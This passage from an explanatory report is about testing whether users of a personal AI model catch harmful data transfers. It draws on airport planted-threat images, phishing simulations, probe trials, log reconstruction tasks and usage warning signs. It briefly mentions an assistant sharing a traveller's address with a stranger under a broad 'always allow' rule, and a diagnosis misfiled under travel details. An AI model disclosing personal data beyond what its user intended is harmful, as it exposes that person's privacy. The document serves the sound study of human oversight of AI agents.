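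The scores reflected a real skill, since screeners who caught more planted images also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint. But the screeners stopped only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so the planted test overstated their performance.

Telling good screeners from weaker ones also took many images. To reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, the airport needed 93 images per screener in the first half-year. It needed 189 in the last, because scores had risen so high that they hardly differed between screeners. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the pictures. The airport planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a traveller with three prompts a day would take almost three years to see 93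 planted cases.

The airport's system could not measure false alarms properly. It counted the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but many of those contained too much liquid or broke some other rule. Makers of assistants would have the same problem if they counted every refusal of a real transfer as a mistake, so the test above also plants legitimate cases.

Planted threats also have to be realistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 planted images. In about one in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out easy bags had a much larger effect, lowering detection by about 10 percentage points. For an assistant, a request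 like "Send your passport to a stranger?" is as easy to spot as a bomb in an empty bag. A fair test would consist mostly of messages like the overlong reply to Northgate, which goes to the right company for a good reason.

Results therefore depend heavily on what testers plant. In ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*, officials said that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests, which implies a true catch rate between about 2% and 12%. The European screeners caught 79%. The tests differed in team, country and items, so the gap is weak evidence about which screeners were better.

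### Does testing people make them better?

Planted tests also make danger seem more common, and people are better at finding things they expect to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search displays for a letter that was usually absent, and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target letter. In their fourth experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of a second letter, which they seldom planted, rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, and that increase could be due to chance. If alerts work similarly, planting health-data cases would make the traveller more likely to notice a stray diagnosis but might do little to help them notice a home address.

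Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a more discouraging result. They hoped that one reader who also saw planted tumours could outperform the two readers that an Australian screening service uses for each scan. Volunteers searched simulated scans, and the planted cases raised the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, but their ability to tell scans with targets from scans without them stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

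Researchers also disagree about whether feedback helps. Becker and colleagues recommend it because people who were told the result of each planted display found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who were not. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, found no support for feedback as a remedy.

Because of these effects, someone who has just seen three planted transfers may refuse more transfers than someone who has seen none. Each person's response to the first planted transfer is therefore the best guide to how untested users behave.

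### Simulated phishing

Many employers send staff fake scam emails and train those who click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training in an eight-month randomised experiment, with ten simulated campaigns and more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation, and concluded that it offered limited value. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* adds that employees who had recently done their annual training were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* says training reduced the rate at which employees fell for them by 1.7%.

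According to SC Media UK's *Awareness Training Shows Common Failures*, 56% of the employees clicked on at least one malicious link, more than a quarter failed at least twice and nearly 10% at least three times. Even a small chance of clicking on each email can produce a figure as high as 56%. If everyone had the same 8% chance of clicking on each of ten emails, about 57% would click at least once, but only 19% would click at least twice and 4% at least three times. The real figures for repeat failures are higher, so some people were probably much more vulnerable than others.

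*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that such data are hard to interpret, because repeated clicking reflects both lasting vulnerability and changes in behaviour. Employers also train people because they clicked, so trained and untrained staff differ from the start. Makers of assistants would have the same problem if they showed a tutorial only to users who failed a planted test and then compared them with everyone else. They should instead choose at random who gets the tutorial.

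The schedule in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) would suit alert tests well. The researchers sent a first round of test emails before any training to get a baseline. After that, each employee got at most one email a month, at a random time, and never saw the same template twice.

### Deceiving the people being tested

All these tests deceive people, if only for a few seconds. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them, and Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted tumours because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Such tests can cause resentment even among employees. Bassetti (2017) observed an Italian airport for two years, and *Airport security contradictions* describes how introducing threat images there had unplanned effects that may escalate workers' resistance.

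A test alert about a traveller's own diagnosis could frighten them, so the maker should ask at set-up whether they accept occasional tests, without saying when the tests will come. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, so some secrecy is compatible with consent. People who agree may be more careful than those who don't, which would make the results look too good. Using paid volunteers with invented medical records would avoid upsetting customers, but volunteers have less to lose from a mistake.

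Tests can also do harm, because a traveller who has seen several may assume that the next alarming alert is another test and approve it. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no planted image. Planted cases should therefore be rare, and the log should label each one as a test so that the traveller never believes a disclosure happened. The maker should also not use someone's test score to blame them for a real mistake.

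### Reconstructing a finished task

A log needs a different test because the traveller reads it after the event. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers finished workflows and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. It suggests measuring the reviewers' accuracy, time taken, missed handoffs between agents, and confidence.

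For the traveller's log, testers could use a day of 60 transfers and ask:

- What health data did the assistant share?
- Which companies received Sam's passport number?
- Who or what authorised each of those transfers?
- Did any transfer break the traveller's instructions?

Some of the days should contain no problems, so that people who see a problem everywhere don't score well. The right answers must come from the planted data, not from the log's own labels. Otherwise, a diagnosis that the software had filed under "travel details" would count as correctly reported.

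*Recall* and *precision* capture different mistakes. Recall is the share of the true recipients that a person names, and precision is the share of the named recipients that are true. If three companies hold the passport number and someone names two of them and one company that doesn't hold it, both are 67%. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) scored people this way on naming the steps and tools in an agent's finished task. It also asked them whether the agent had completed the task, gave them set questions about how it had done the work, and had them carry out a follow-up task themselves. For the traveller's log, the follow-up could be to write a rule that would have stopped the bad transfer.

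Testers should also ask how sure people are, because a display can raise confidence without raising accuracy, as the combined checklist and trace did. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and always giving 50% confidence scores 0.25. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, the score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with organised evidence.

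Before testing readers, the maker should check that the log contains the answers. If a traveller can't say who authorised a transfer, the log may not record it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) examined whether records of several agents working together show which one caused a problem. The records from a protocol called ANP scored 0% on a measure that combines precision and recall. They listed the messages but did not link a request and its result to the agent that used them or to what happened next. With those links added, scores rose to between 83.3% and 100%.

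### Warning signs in ordinary use

Planted tests are occasional, so the maker also needs signs that it can watch every day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how many they approve an hour, how long requests wait and how often reviewers overrule the agent. For a personal assistant, four signs stand out:

| Sign | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
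|---|---|---|
| Approvals within a second or two | The person did not read the whole alert | Whether the title told them enough |
| Growing use of "Always allow" | More data leaves without a prompt | Whether the rules are narrow and sensible |
| Muted notifications | Warnings no longer arrive in time to limit damage | Whether the person reads them later in the app |
| A log that nobody opens | The log is not helping the user find mistakes | Whether there were any mistakes to find |

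A user who approves an alert in two seconds has had about enough time to read "Send your heart diagnosis to Northgate Travel Insurance?" but not enough to also read the message, the insurer's question and the warning below. A slow approval doesn't show that the user read them either, since the phone may have been in a pocket.

Standing permissions can spread quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of active command-line users with a rule allowing some shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The breadth of the rules matters more than their number. Telling an assistant to "always send my arrival time to hotels I have booked" is harmless, but a rule to "always allow messages" let a stranger get Matt Robb's address.

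Muted alerts and unopened logs are harder to interpret. Some people mute alerts because they check a digest every evening, and a traveller whose assistant has made no mistakes loses nothing by ignoring the log. Opening the log is also weak evidence that it works, since someone can scroll past an entry showing that the assistant shared a diagnosis.

A sudden change in any of these signs is more useful than its level. If two-second approvals double after an update, the maker can plant the same test cases among a few hundred of the affected users and among users who still have the old version, to see whether the updated group also catches fewer harmful transfers.
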